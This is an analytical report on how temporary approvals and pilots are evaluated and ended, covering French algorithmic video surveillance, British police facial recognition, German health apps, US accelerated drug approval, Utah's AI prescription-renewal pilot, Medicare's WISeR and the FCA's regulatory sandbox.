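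Ripost also lets police use the software around buildings and public places that face a special risk of terrorism or serious harm, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. Previously, they could use it only around particular events. A ministerial order will list the buildings. Authorisations can last three months instead of one, and prefects can renew them for as long as the threat continues (La Quadrature du Net, *Loi RIPOST adoptée*, 2026). The experiment was originally due to expire in less than two years and will now last about seven.

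### Arguments for and against renewal

Supporters of the software point out that SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, who cannot watch them all. The software could help operators by directing them to the right screen without identifying anyone, and a person still makes every decision. The Comité d'évaluation found no breach of the law and no discriminatory use of the system. Its public survey found broad support in principle, along with concerns about safeguards.

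The conditions of the Olympic trial could explain most of its disappointing results. Operators had about four months to adjust the software before the Games, and did so partly in fine weather, so heavy rain at the start caused errors. Thousands of extra police made automatic alerts unnecessary. Véronique Riotton, who handled the security part of the 2030 Olympics bill in France's National Assembly, told its law committee in late 2025 that time had run short in 2024 and gave the software as an example. She saw this as a reason to start preparing early for 2030.

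These explanations are plausible, and the committee had offered several of them. It found that operators got better at using the software over time and that the software was most useful where there were few staff, for example on railway tracks at night. But every explanation of a weak result was also a reason to continue. Interventions were few because there had been too many police officers, false alerts were common because there had been too little time to adjust the cameras, and statistics were missing because officers needed more practice. Strong results would also have been a reason to continue, and because nobody had set a success criterion, no result would have counted clearly against renewal.

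It can be reasonable to extend a trial that was too short to settle the question, if the second trial is designed to settle it. Here, the second trial would need to measure missed events, test several products in everyday conditions and set a minimum standard for each kind of alert. On the evidence of the first trial, detection of people in forbidden zones worked well enough to deserve another trial, but fire and fall detection should have gone back to the laboratory.

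The negotiators for the two chambers agreed on more ethical support for the staff involved, according to the meeting record published by the Sénat. But when Ripost passed, La Quadrature du Net could not tell whether the evaluation committee would continue. Ripost also extended the permission well before the second trial period could produce any results, and opened the way to everyday use at sensitive sites, which the first trial had not tested.

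La Quadrature du Net sees the extensions as a strategy of small steps, in which each one looks modest and parliament never fully debates permanent use. It notes that the authorities had already found a sufficient risk of terrorism or serious harm at Taylor Swift concerts and a music awards ceremony. If they interpret the new law as broadly, repeated three-month authorisations could amount to permanent surveillance. The group predicted that the experiment would last, and the extensions so far have proved it right, but they aren't evidence that anyone planned this from the start.

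CNIL had warned in 2019 that it would be unethical to use experiments to get people used to intrusive surveillance. According to the evaluation committee, some members of parliament proposed general use of such software before the experiment had begun. In May 2026 senators received another bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), whose title means "Bill to generalise algorithmic video protection".

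Opponents also doubt that the safeguards work in practice. France's rights ombudsman warned that people could not effectively challenge an authorisation in court, and left-wing members of the Assemblée nationale proposed that prefects publish each authorisation at least a month before use began. In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), opponents of renewal said that some cities were already using such software illegally. An expiry date does little to restrain users who never relied on the permission. The evaluation committee had heard similar reports of illegal use and mentioned the bridge at Saint-Nazaire, where the local authority had installed a system in June 2023 and was fighting the prefecture's objections in court.

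### Facial recognition in Britain

British police have gone further than the French experiment allowed by using live facial recognition to check passers-by against a watchlist of people they are looking for. South Wales Police used it around the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, and more than nine in ten of about 2,500 alerts were false. The force blamed poor watchlist photographs and said no false match had led to an arrest.

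London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) held ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of them and reported in 2019 that they could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. They also criticised the design. The Met had focused more on whether the technology worked than on whether it was useful for policing. Officers also made real arrests during what was supposed to be research, so it was unclear whether passers-by were taking part in a study or a police operation. The Met began regular use in early 2020.

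In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully in using facial recognition to scan Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and its data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also failed to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, a check that the supplier's commercial secrecy had made harder.

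The judges accepted that the benefits of live facial recognition had outweighed the small intrusion on Bridges, and they did not ban it. A force could resume using it once it had written better rules and tested for bias. The ruling made testing for bias a legal duty because police can't simply trust a supplier's assurance that its product treats everyone equally. But it did not require police to show that the technology catches more wanted people than other methods, or to stop using it after a set time.

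### Croydon and the London railways

The Met usually uses cameras mounted on vans, but in October 2025 it began a pilot with fixed cameras in central Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people walked past them, and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by. The police then expanded their use of the technology.

The arrests show that the system can find wanted people, which was in doubt after the early trials. They don't show how many of these people police would have caught anyway at home, at work or during ordinary stops, or what the same officers could have achieved with other work.

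A daily random draw like the one in the Los Angeles trial would have suited fixed cameras, provided the same number of officers were on duty whether the cameras were on or off. The police would also have needed to count wrongful stops and follow cases through the courts, because not every arrest leads to a conviction.

A trial on London's railways had very different results. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that railway police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match, and no arrests resulted directly from facial recognition. According to the headline, use of the technology in London was still expanding.

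At Croydon's rate, the half a million faces scanned on the railways would have led to about 184 arrests. Chance can't explain why there were none. By the rule of three, no arrests from 500,000 faces suggests a true rate of at most about 6 per million, while Croydon's was about 370 per million. The explanation probably lies in where the cameras were, who was on the watchlist, or how officers responded to alerts. Success or failure in one place is therefore weak evidence about whether the cameras would work in another.

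The police answer their critics with figures from wider use. The Met reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts among more than three million faces. This is a great improvement on the early trials. But the Met's preferred error rate, ten in three million, is low mostly because hardly anyone who walks past a camera triggers an alert. For someone whom officers stop, the share of alerts that were false is more relevant. That share was about one in 200, since there were about 2,000 alerts that year.

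Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were black. The Met considered the numbers too small to show bias, and ten cases are too few to estimate a difference precisely. Judging whether eight out of ten is surprising also requires knowing the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras, which depends on where the police put the cameras. Since the Bridges ruling, police have had a duty to investigate possible bias, and they can't conclude that there is none just because they lack data.

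When the Croydon and railway trials began, Parliament had passed no law specifically on live facial recognition. Police relied on their general powers, on data protection, human rights and equality law, and on their own policies. The Home Office consulted on a dedicated legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. In the meantime, police forces could start, extend and expand pilots without a vote in Parliament, and no expiry date required anyone to reconsider them.

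### Trials as experiments on people

Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Police Technology Experiments* (2025) that police are experimenting on people when they adopt unproven surveillance tools. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences who experiment on people usually need a clear hypothesis, approval from an ethics board, a plan to minimise harm, participants' consent and a fair way of choosing them. Joh finds that American police departments meet none of these requirements. If a tool fails, people face unjustified stops and arrests, often in poor neighbourhoods with many black or Hispanic residents.

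Joh uses the Californian city of Santa Cruz to show how quickly enthusiasm can fade. In 2011 *Time* magazine named its predictive policing programme one of the year's best inventions, and in 2020 the city became the first in the United States to ban the technology. Joh argues that adoption is easy because American constitutional law places few limits on collecting data in public, federal grants pay for equipment, and companies offer free trials and discounts. A free trial gives the police little reason to ask in advance what they hope to learn from it.

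Police can't ask every passer-by for consent. In research, an ethics board can waive individual consent when a study poses little risk and would otherwise be impossible, provided that the researchers inform the public and the likely benefits justify the risk. People disagree about whether live facial recognition poses little risk, but under these rules an independent board would at least have to decide this before the cameras went up.

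Police might also object that they constantly try new methods, from patrol routes to radios, and that an ethics review of every change would paralyse them. Joh's argument is strongest for tools whose errors lead directly to stops or arrests, and which police use on large numbers of people they don't suspect of anything. But the rules should not apply only when police call something a trial, because police could then avoid review by skipping the trial and going straight to regular use.

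By these standards, the French experiment did better than the British pilots. CNIL reviewed the rules, the government told the public about the experiment, and outsiders evaluated the results. But attendees could not opt out, because the decree removed the right to object, which data protection law often gives them. The committee also noted that the software sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. It warned that this could lead to closer surveillance of homeless people if operators misused the system.

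An ethics review would probably have improved the evidence too. A board would have asked SNCF and RATP how they planned to count missed events, and could have withheld permission until they had an answer. It would have asked the Met what the Croydon cameras were supposed to achieve beyond ordinary policing, and how many wrongful stops would be too many. Joh remarks that police would never test their own safety equipment as loosely as they test these tools on the public.

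## Provisional approval in health care

Provisional approval is permission or payment that an authority grants before full evidence exists, on condition that the evidence follows by a deadline. Health regulators have used it for more than 30 years, long enough to count how many products later proved beneficial and how many failed but stayed in use. Unlike the French surveillance experiment, these schemes usually name a study that the maker must complete, so the regulator can at least tell when it is overdue.

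### Germany's prescription apps

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe apps that the statutory health insurers pay for. A digital health application, or DiGA from its German name, might guide a patient through exercises for back pain or a course of therapy for panic attacks. The maker applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), which decides within three months. BfArM checks data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and looks for proof that the app improves patients' health or their care.

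A maker without that proof can ask for a provisional listing if the app is in a lower risk class. The maker must give plausible grounds for expecting a benefit and submit a study plan from an independent institute. The insurers must then pay for the app as they would for a proven one. The proof is due after 12 months, or after 24 if BfArM extends the trial. If the proof doesn't arrive or doesn't convince BfArM, the app should come off the list.

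The insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), counted 74 listed apps by the end of 2025, 60 of which had entered provisionally. Of those 60, BfArM had made 34 permanent and removed 16, about a third of the 50 whose trials had ended. The other 10 were still on trial. About one in five of the 34 became permanent only for a narrower range of uses.

Extensions were normal. Trials lasted 20 months on average, and 30 of the 34 successful apps needed more than a year. Half took 24 months or longer.

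Makers have good reason to ask for more time, because they set their own price until a negotiated one takes effect. For the 40 apps with a negotiated price, the average price, usually for 90 days' use, fell from €552 to €227. The negotiated price applies from the 13th month after listing, but the two sides can't agree on it until the trial ends. Insurers therefore keep paying the maker's price and claim the difference back later.

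Suppose 1,000 patients a year use a €552 app during a two-year trial. The maker collects €552,000 each year and keeps the first year's money whether or not the app succeeds. If it succeeds and the new price is €227, the maker owes back €325,000 of the second year's money; if it fails, the maker owes back all of it. An extension is in effect a loan from the insurers to a company that may be unable to repay it. Nine makers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025, and the insurers were at risk of losing more than €25 million in claims over removed apps alone.

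The migraine app sinCephalea shows how removal can be delayed even when the regulator enforces a deadline. BfArM listed the app provisionally in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later, having found no proof of benefit. A court then ordered BfArM to put it back while the maker's lawsuit continued. The insurers kept paying €690 per prescription, and the maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025. The app left the list only in January 2026, after a higher court's decision. The insurers could lose more than €10 million on the app.

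GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. Its figures support the pricing change better than they support abolition. Insurers spent about €7.5 million on the 16 failed apps in their first year on the list, less than 2 per cent of the roughly €400 million they have spent on all apps. Negotiated prices would have saved insurers €56 million in apps' first years, most of it on apps that BfArM did not remove.

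### How good the German studies are

Makers and insurers disagree about the evidence too. The *DiGA-Report 2025* from SVDGV (2026), an association of app makers, points out that every permanently listed app has evidence from randomised trials. When the insurers discussed the quality of the evidence in an earlier report, SVDGV (2025) objected that judging it was BfArM's job and that the insurers had not examined the studies themselves. BVMed, the medical technology association, calls the insurers' latest conclusions one-sided and asks whether opaque or very demanding requirements are part of the problem.

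Randomised trials are a higher standard than any police force in the previous section met, but they still have weaknesses. Patients usually know whether they have the app. The control group often gets ordinary care or a place on a waiting list, and the main result often comes from patients' answers to a questionnaire. People who hoped for an app and got one may report feeling better even if the app has no effect.

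Dropouts add to the uncertainty. If 100 people start using an app, 40 give up, and 40 of the other 60 improve, the success rate is 67 per cent among those who finish but 40 per cent if everyone who gave up counts as a failure. Researchers can estimate the missing answers statistically, but the estimates depend on assumptions about why people left.

The trial period also produces less evidence than its name suggests. The proof comes from a separate study of a few hundred patients, while tens of thousands of others may use the app on prescription without adding to that evidence. A draft regulation would require makers to send BfArM data on use, satisfaction and patients' own reports of their health from April 2027. According to GKV-Spitzenverband, some makers have advertised provisionally listed apps as clinically proven, so users may not realise that the proof is still missing.

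### Accelerated approval of drugs in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for drugs against serious diseases. A drug qualifies by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs this is often tumour shrinkage, which doctors can see within months, whereas showing that patients live longer may take years. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't carry it out diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval. It doesn't have to, and the approval has no expiry date, so a company can keep selling a drug while its trial runs late.

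Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024, *JAMA*) followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 of them (63 per cent) to regular approval, ten (22 per cent) had been withdrawn, and seven (15 per cent) were still pending. Only 20 of the 46 (43 per cent) had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had converted more than 20 because it also accepts other results, such as a delay in tumour growth, as confirmation. But the typical time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the decade they studied.

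A drug doesn't always lose its approval for a use when the confirmatory trial fails. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in the *BMJ*, found 18 uses of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had failed to improve their main outcome. Companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11, the FDA had revoked one, and six remained on the label. The revoked use was Avastin for advanced breast cancer, which the FDA had approved in 2008 because the drug delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and did not show that patients lived longer. The FDA proposed withdrawal in December 2010 and completed it 11 months later. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer.

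Late confirmatory trials are a bigger problem than failed ones. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of them past their original completion date. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs whose trials were overdue.

Approving a drug can itself delay the trial meant to confirm that it works. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. American doctors soon treated it as standard care, and few pregnant women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the company recruited mostly in Russia and Ukraine. The 2019 results covered about 1,700 women. Of those on the drug, 11.0 per cent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The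 FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company argued that the drug might still work for American women at higher risk. Makena left the market in April 2023, 12 years after its approval and four years after the trial failed.

### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is an offence. Congress also replaced the long hearing that had delayed Makena's removal with a shorter procedure, in which the company can still respond in writing and meet the FDA's commissioner.

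The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and took about seven months from proposing withdrawal to its final decision in February 2024. Withdrawing Makena had taken 30 months. This comparison overstates the reform's effect, because Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so no patients or doctors depended on it and the company had little revenue to defend.

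The FDA's power to insist that confirmatory trials start early may matter more. In March 2024 the agency refused to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron, and the company said the only obstacle was enrollment progress in its confirmatory trials. After such a refusal, patients wait some months longer for a drug that may work, but the trial recruits most of its control group while they can't yet get the drug elsewhere. Makena's maker had found that recruitment very hard.

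### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law strictly allows this, but Utah has waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company Doctronic signed in October 2025.

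A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes vitamins and antihistamines, but also blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat.

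The agreement lowers the amount of human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

These numbers limit what the pilot can show. By the rule of three, finding no serious injuries among 250 patients would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 1.2 per cent, and finding none among 1,250 with a rate as high as 0.24 per cent. If the system makes 2,000 renewals a month in phase three and two of them are dangerous, a 5 per cent sample has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of the two.

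Doctronic must report how often the system approves requests, how often doctors agree with it and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor. The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no pass marks for them. Utah's terms for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, are better because they include pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

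The 98 per cent rule allows at most four disagreements in 250, which makes it a useful filter for so small a sample. If doctors truly disagreed with a system 3 per cent of the time, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing. With a true disagreement rate of 1 per cent, the chance would rise to about 89 per cent.

Doctronic's early results would probably not have passed it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had approved 97 per cent of the recommendations. Among the cases the system declined to renew, doctors considered 31 per cent of the clinical referrals too cautious.

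A 98 per cent standard may be stricter than the one doctors meet. Utah officials told the state's medical board, in a presentation titled *Healthcare AI*, that doctors agreed with the system about as often as with each other. If doctors agree with each other on only 91 per cent of renewals, a doctor would fail Legion's test. That is a reason to set a different standard before the results come in, such as the doctors' own rate of agreement less a small margin.

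Agreement is also a weak measure of safety. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The doctors judged each case on the information the system had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the doctor and the system could agree on the same mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to patients' existing health records to catch such omissions, and the state later tightened its requirements on records.

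The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its public page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the state knew of no serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic, which analysed the disputed cases itself, rated their risk as minor to moderate at most. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one.

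### Ending the Utah pilot

The terms of the Utah pilot make it easy to end. Either side can terminate the agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection from the state's rules. Patients could go back to renewing prescriptions through their doctors. Otherwise, the agreement runs for 12 months from signature, to October 2026, with one possible extension of up to a year. But much of the first year had passed before the system treated enough patients to leave phase one, so a decision on an extension would have to be based mainly on agreement rates.

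In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), arguing that a doctor still checked every renewal. It added that the state could cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met", but the pilot has no pass marks, so it is unclear what would count as failing to meet them. The board has only an advisory role, although it and the state have since set up a joint working group.

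The department's argument holds only for phase one, when an error by the system reaches a patient only if a doctor misses it too. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous.

The policy is spreading faster than evidence about it is accumulating. The state mentioned about 40 new pilot proposals in its presentation. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI had their own pilots and two of Utah's large health systems had signed on. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk, but warns that approving one use of AI in health care quickly leads to many more than anyone first expected.

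### Devices that change after approval

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it too cautious. This may well help patients, but the doctors' 91 per cent rate of agreement with the system would then apply to an earlier version. The change would probably also increase wrong approvals, which are more dangerous than wrong refusals. The agreement that sets out the phases counts patients towards each one whether or not the software has changed.

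Medical device manufacturers ordinarily need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI devices whose software improves every few months, this would either delay useful updates or discourage companies from making them. The December 2022 law therefore allowed predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA approve future changes when it approves the device.

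The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides such a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new type of scanner. It then sets out a protocol with the data it will use, the tests each new version must pass and the way it will deliver the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. If a new version passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If the version fails, or if the change goes beyond the plan, the manufacturer can't use this route.

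This amounts to staged deployment with success criteria fixed in advance, which is more than Utah asked of Doctronic. The weak point is the choice of version that each update is compared with. Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of tumours and every update may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the version before, to allow for chance in the tests. After five updates it could find only 80 per cent, even though each one passed. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in the journal *Biometrics*, showed that some plausible approval rules permit this gradual decline, which statisticians call bio-creep. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA originally approved would stop the decline at 88 per cent.

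A version that is too weak can also pass a test by chance. If each test has a 5 per cent risk of passing such a version, and the company submits ten of them, the risk that at least one gets through is about 40 per cent. Reusing the same test images makes this worse, because developers gradually fit the software to them. A plan can reduce both risks by using fresh test data and limiting the total chance of error across all updates.

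Even a well-designed plan usually tests an update's accuracy on stored cases. Such a test can show that a new version finds more tumours in old mammograms, as researchers found for the software in the Swedish screening trial, but not how radiologists will respond when the software marks twice as many areas. The original clinical evidence covers software and people together, but only the software is retested after an update.

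### A six-year pilot in Medicare

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a pilot in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Medicare's administrators started it in six states in January 2026 and scheduled it to end on 31 December 2031. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments it considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Doctors can ask for authorisation in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Only a human clinician can refuse a request.

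Unlike the French surveillance law, the statute behind WISeR sets a success criterion for pilots. The health secretary must end or change a pilot unless it is likely to cut spending without lowering quality, or to raise quality without more spending. Medicare's chief actuary has to certify the effect on spending. A pilot that passes can expand nationwide without a new act of Congress. An earlier scheme that required advance authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips began in three states in 2014, cut spending sharply and later expanded nationwide this way.

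WISeR's design makes quality harder to judge than spending. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save, so they profit from refusals, although it adjusts the payments for the quality of their work. Savings appear as soon as a company refuses a request, but the harm to a patient who needed the treatment may take several years to appear. Each state also has a single company, so a difference between Texas and Ohio could be due to the company, the software or the state.

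Six years is long enough to detect slow harms that most AI pilots would miss. But in that time the companies will probably replace their models several times, and hospitals will build their billing around the new reviews. By 2031 the evaluators may know a good deal about the effects of AI review in general, but much less about the system then in use.

### What made removal happen

| Scheme | If the evidence is missing | What the maker loses by waiting |
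|---|---|---|
| German apps | The listing should end after 12 months, or 24 with an extension | All payments from the 13th month, if it can repay them |
| US accelerated approval | The approval continues until the FDA or the company acts | Little, while sales continue |
| Utah and Doctronic | The agreement ends after one year, or two with an extension | Its exemption from state rules |
| WISeR | The pilot ends in 2031, or earlier if the health secretary finds that it fails | Its share of savings, once the pilot ends |

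Germany removed about a third of the provisionally approved apps it had decided on, after trials that averaged 20 months across successes and failures. Among the US cancer drugs, 22 per cent had been withdrawn after a median of more than six years, and another 15 per cent were still awaiting a decision. The rules explain only part of this difference. Patients with advanced cancer may have no other treatment, and a trial that measures survival takes longer than one that measures back pain.

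The default rule probably explains much of the rest. When the proof is missing, a German maker has to persuade BfArM or a court to keep the app, while in the United States the FDA has to make the case for withdrawing the drug. Makena's maker used that process to keep selling the drug for years after its trial failed. In Germany, sinCephalea's maker could get a similar delay only because a court suspended the default.

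A clear test also made removal easier. BfArM could remove an app because its maker hadn't produced a required result, and most of the withdrawn cancer drugs had first failed a trial with a stated main outcome. Companies made nearly all of these withdrawals themselves, but the FDA had the power to force them and in 2021 began a public review of approvals with disappointing trials. Utah can cancel its agreement more easily than the FDA can withdraw a drug, but it has not said what result would lead it to do so.

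The German repayment rule has had a weaker effect than intended. Having to repay everything from the 13th month on should make a company with a poor app give up early, but only two of the 16 failed apps left the list within their first year. A company close to insolvency has little to lose from waiting, since it couldn't repay the insurers anyway. Holding the disputed part of the price in a separate account until BfArM decides would remove the advantage of waiting and spare insurers from pursuing bankrupt companies.

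## Regulatory sandboxes and experimental regimes in finance and beyond

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and investment firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own. A firm in the British sandbox only has to give the FCA a report on its own test, while the maker of a provisionally listed health app in Germany has to prove to the regulator there that patients benefit.

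### The British sandbox from application to exit

A firm applies to the FCA's regulatory sandbox with a plan to test its product on real customers. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require the plan to have clear objectives, limits and success criteria, and the firm to have safeguards for its customers. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff take two or three weeks to check whether the application qualifies, and a panel of senior officials then takes another 8 to 12 weeks to decide. Firms that fail the first check get no detailed feedback and can't appeal.

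An accepted firm spends about four weeks preparing the test with a case officer. If it isn't yet authorised to sell financial services, it also needs a restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test. Testing usually lasts about six months, and the firm sends the FCA a final report within three months of finishing. A firm with restricted authorisation must then apply again to have the restrictions lifted, so it can't expand beyond the test without the FCA's approval. This requirement doesn't apply to an established bank, which already has full authorisation.

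The evidence that the sandbox works is weaker than its procedure. Each firm proposes its own success criteria, and the FCA keeps proposals confidential. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, which reviewed the first year, counted it as a success that 75 per cent of the first group had completed their tests and that around 90 per cent of those were heading for a wider launch. Neither figure measures whether the products harmed customers.

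Some firms also struggled to find customers for their tests, according to Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report*. If a firm tests a product on 300 people and harms none of them, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 100, by the rule of three. Six months is also too short for many financial products, since borrowers who will default on a five-year loan are often still paying then.

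Getting into the FCA's sandbox has become harder. In the year to March 2025, 52 firms applied and the FCA accepted 16. The following year, 142 applied and it accepted 14. In *Theme 4*, a review of its work on innovation, the FCA attributed the lower acceptance rate to the number of applications and to firms using its other support services. Results from such a selective group are a poor guide to how an ordinary newcomer would behave.

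### What investors learned

The best-known evaluation of the sandbox, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), examines whether admission helps young financial technology firms raise capital. It uses funding data from 2014 to mid-2019 for the 118 firms in the first five groups. Because the groups entered at different times, firms that had not yet joined could serve as a control group for those that had. This resembles a stepped-wedge trial, except that the order of entry was not randomized.

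In the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15 per cent more money than firms that joined later, a difference of roughly $700,000. Their chance of raising any money rose by half. Cornelli and colleagues also compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered, matched on age, industry, location and the chief executive's sex, and got almost the same result.

A start-up may apply to a sandbox just when it is ready to approach investors, and would then have raised more money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no difference in funding trends between earlier and later entrants beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

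The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, while most tests were still running or had just ended. By the fourth quarter it was small and not statistically significant. Investors were apparently responding to the FCA's decision to admit the firm, before they could know much about how the test had gone. Consistent with this, small and young firms, which investors know least about, gained most, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officers' advice also helped.

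None of this measures harm to consumers. A lender that misleads its customers may still attract investors if it is profitable. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that the sandbox was too new to assess its effects on consumers or on financial stability. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a version of the same paper revised in 2023, adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents, but a firm can do both while its customers lose money. A study of harm would need to compare complaints, defaults and losses among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms outside the sandbox.

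Admission may influence customers too. Another study of the British sandbox, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), quotes interviews by the consultancy Deloitte in which firms said acceptance made them more credible to investors and customers. A customer could easily take acceptance as a sign that the product is safe, even though the FCA says it doesn't pick winners.

### AI Live Testing

In October 2025, the FCA began AI Live Testing, a separate programme in which firms try AI systems in real use while the FCA and Advai, an AI testing company, advise them on risks and monitoring. The first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second, which started in April 2026, has eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS (FCA, 2026). Firms in the second group are testing agents that make payments, software that detects money laundering, and tools that explain credit scores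 to consumers.

Before AI Live Testing started, the FCA asked companies and other organisations what they wanted from it. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) shows that the criteria for success were unsettled. Respondents asked whether a system had to be 90 or 95 per cent accurate, and whether it had to match a human or do much better. The FCA announced the second group of participants without naming a common pass mark.

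Respondents also wanted the FCA to separate live testing from its supervision of the same firms. That would probably make firms more open about faults. But officials who learned of a harmful system during a test would have to decide whether to tell colleagues who could act on it, so the rules for such cases should be clear before testing starts.

The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027, after the second group finishes at the end of 2026. Its guidance in *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, already draws partly on the tests for examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. An example of good record-keeping can help other firms even if nobody has measured its effect, but a claim that an AI adviser leaves customers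 better off would need the evaluation and probably a control group.

### Upstart's no-action letter

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried a different approach with Upstart, an online lender whose machine-learning model uses an applicant's education and job history as well as ordinary credit records. Such data can help people with short credit histories, but it can also disadvantage black or Hispanic applicants even if it doesn't include race, which could violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

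In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart, stating that staff did not intend to recommend enforcement against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter lasted three years and did not bind other regulators or stop private lawsuits. In return, Upstart had to test its credit model for discrimination, compare it with a traditional one and send the results to the bureau.

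The bureau published the comparison in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than the traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 per cent lower (equivalent to a cut from 20 per cent to 16.8). Approvals rose by 23 to 29 per cent in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. The bureau also reported that tests of approvals and prices for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that called for further analysis.

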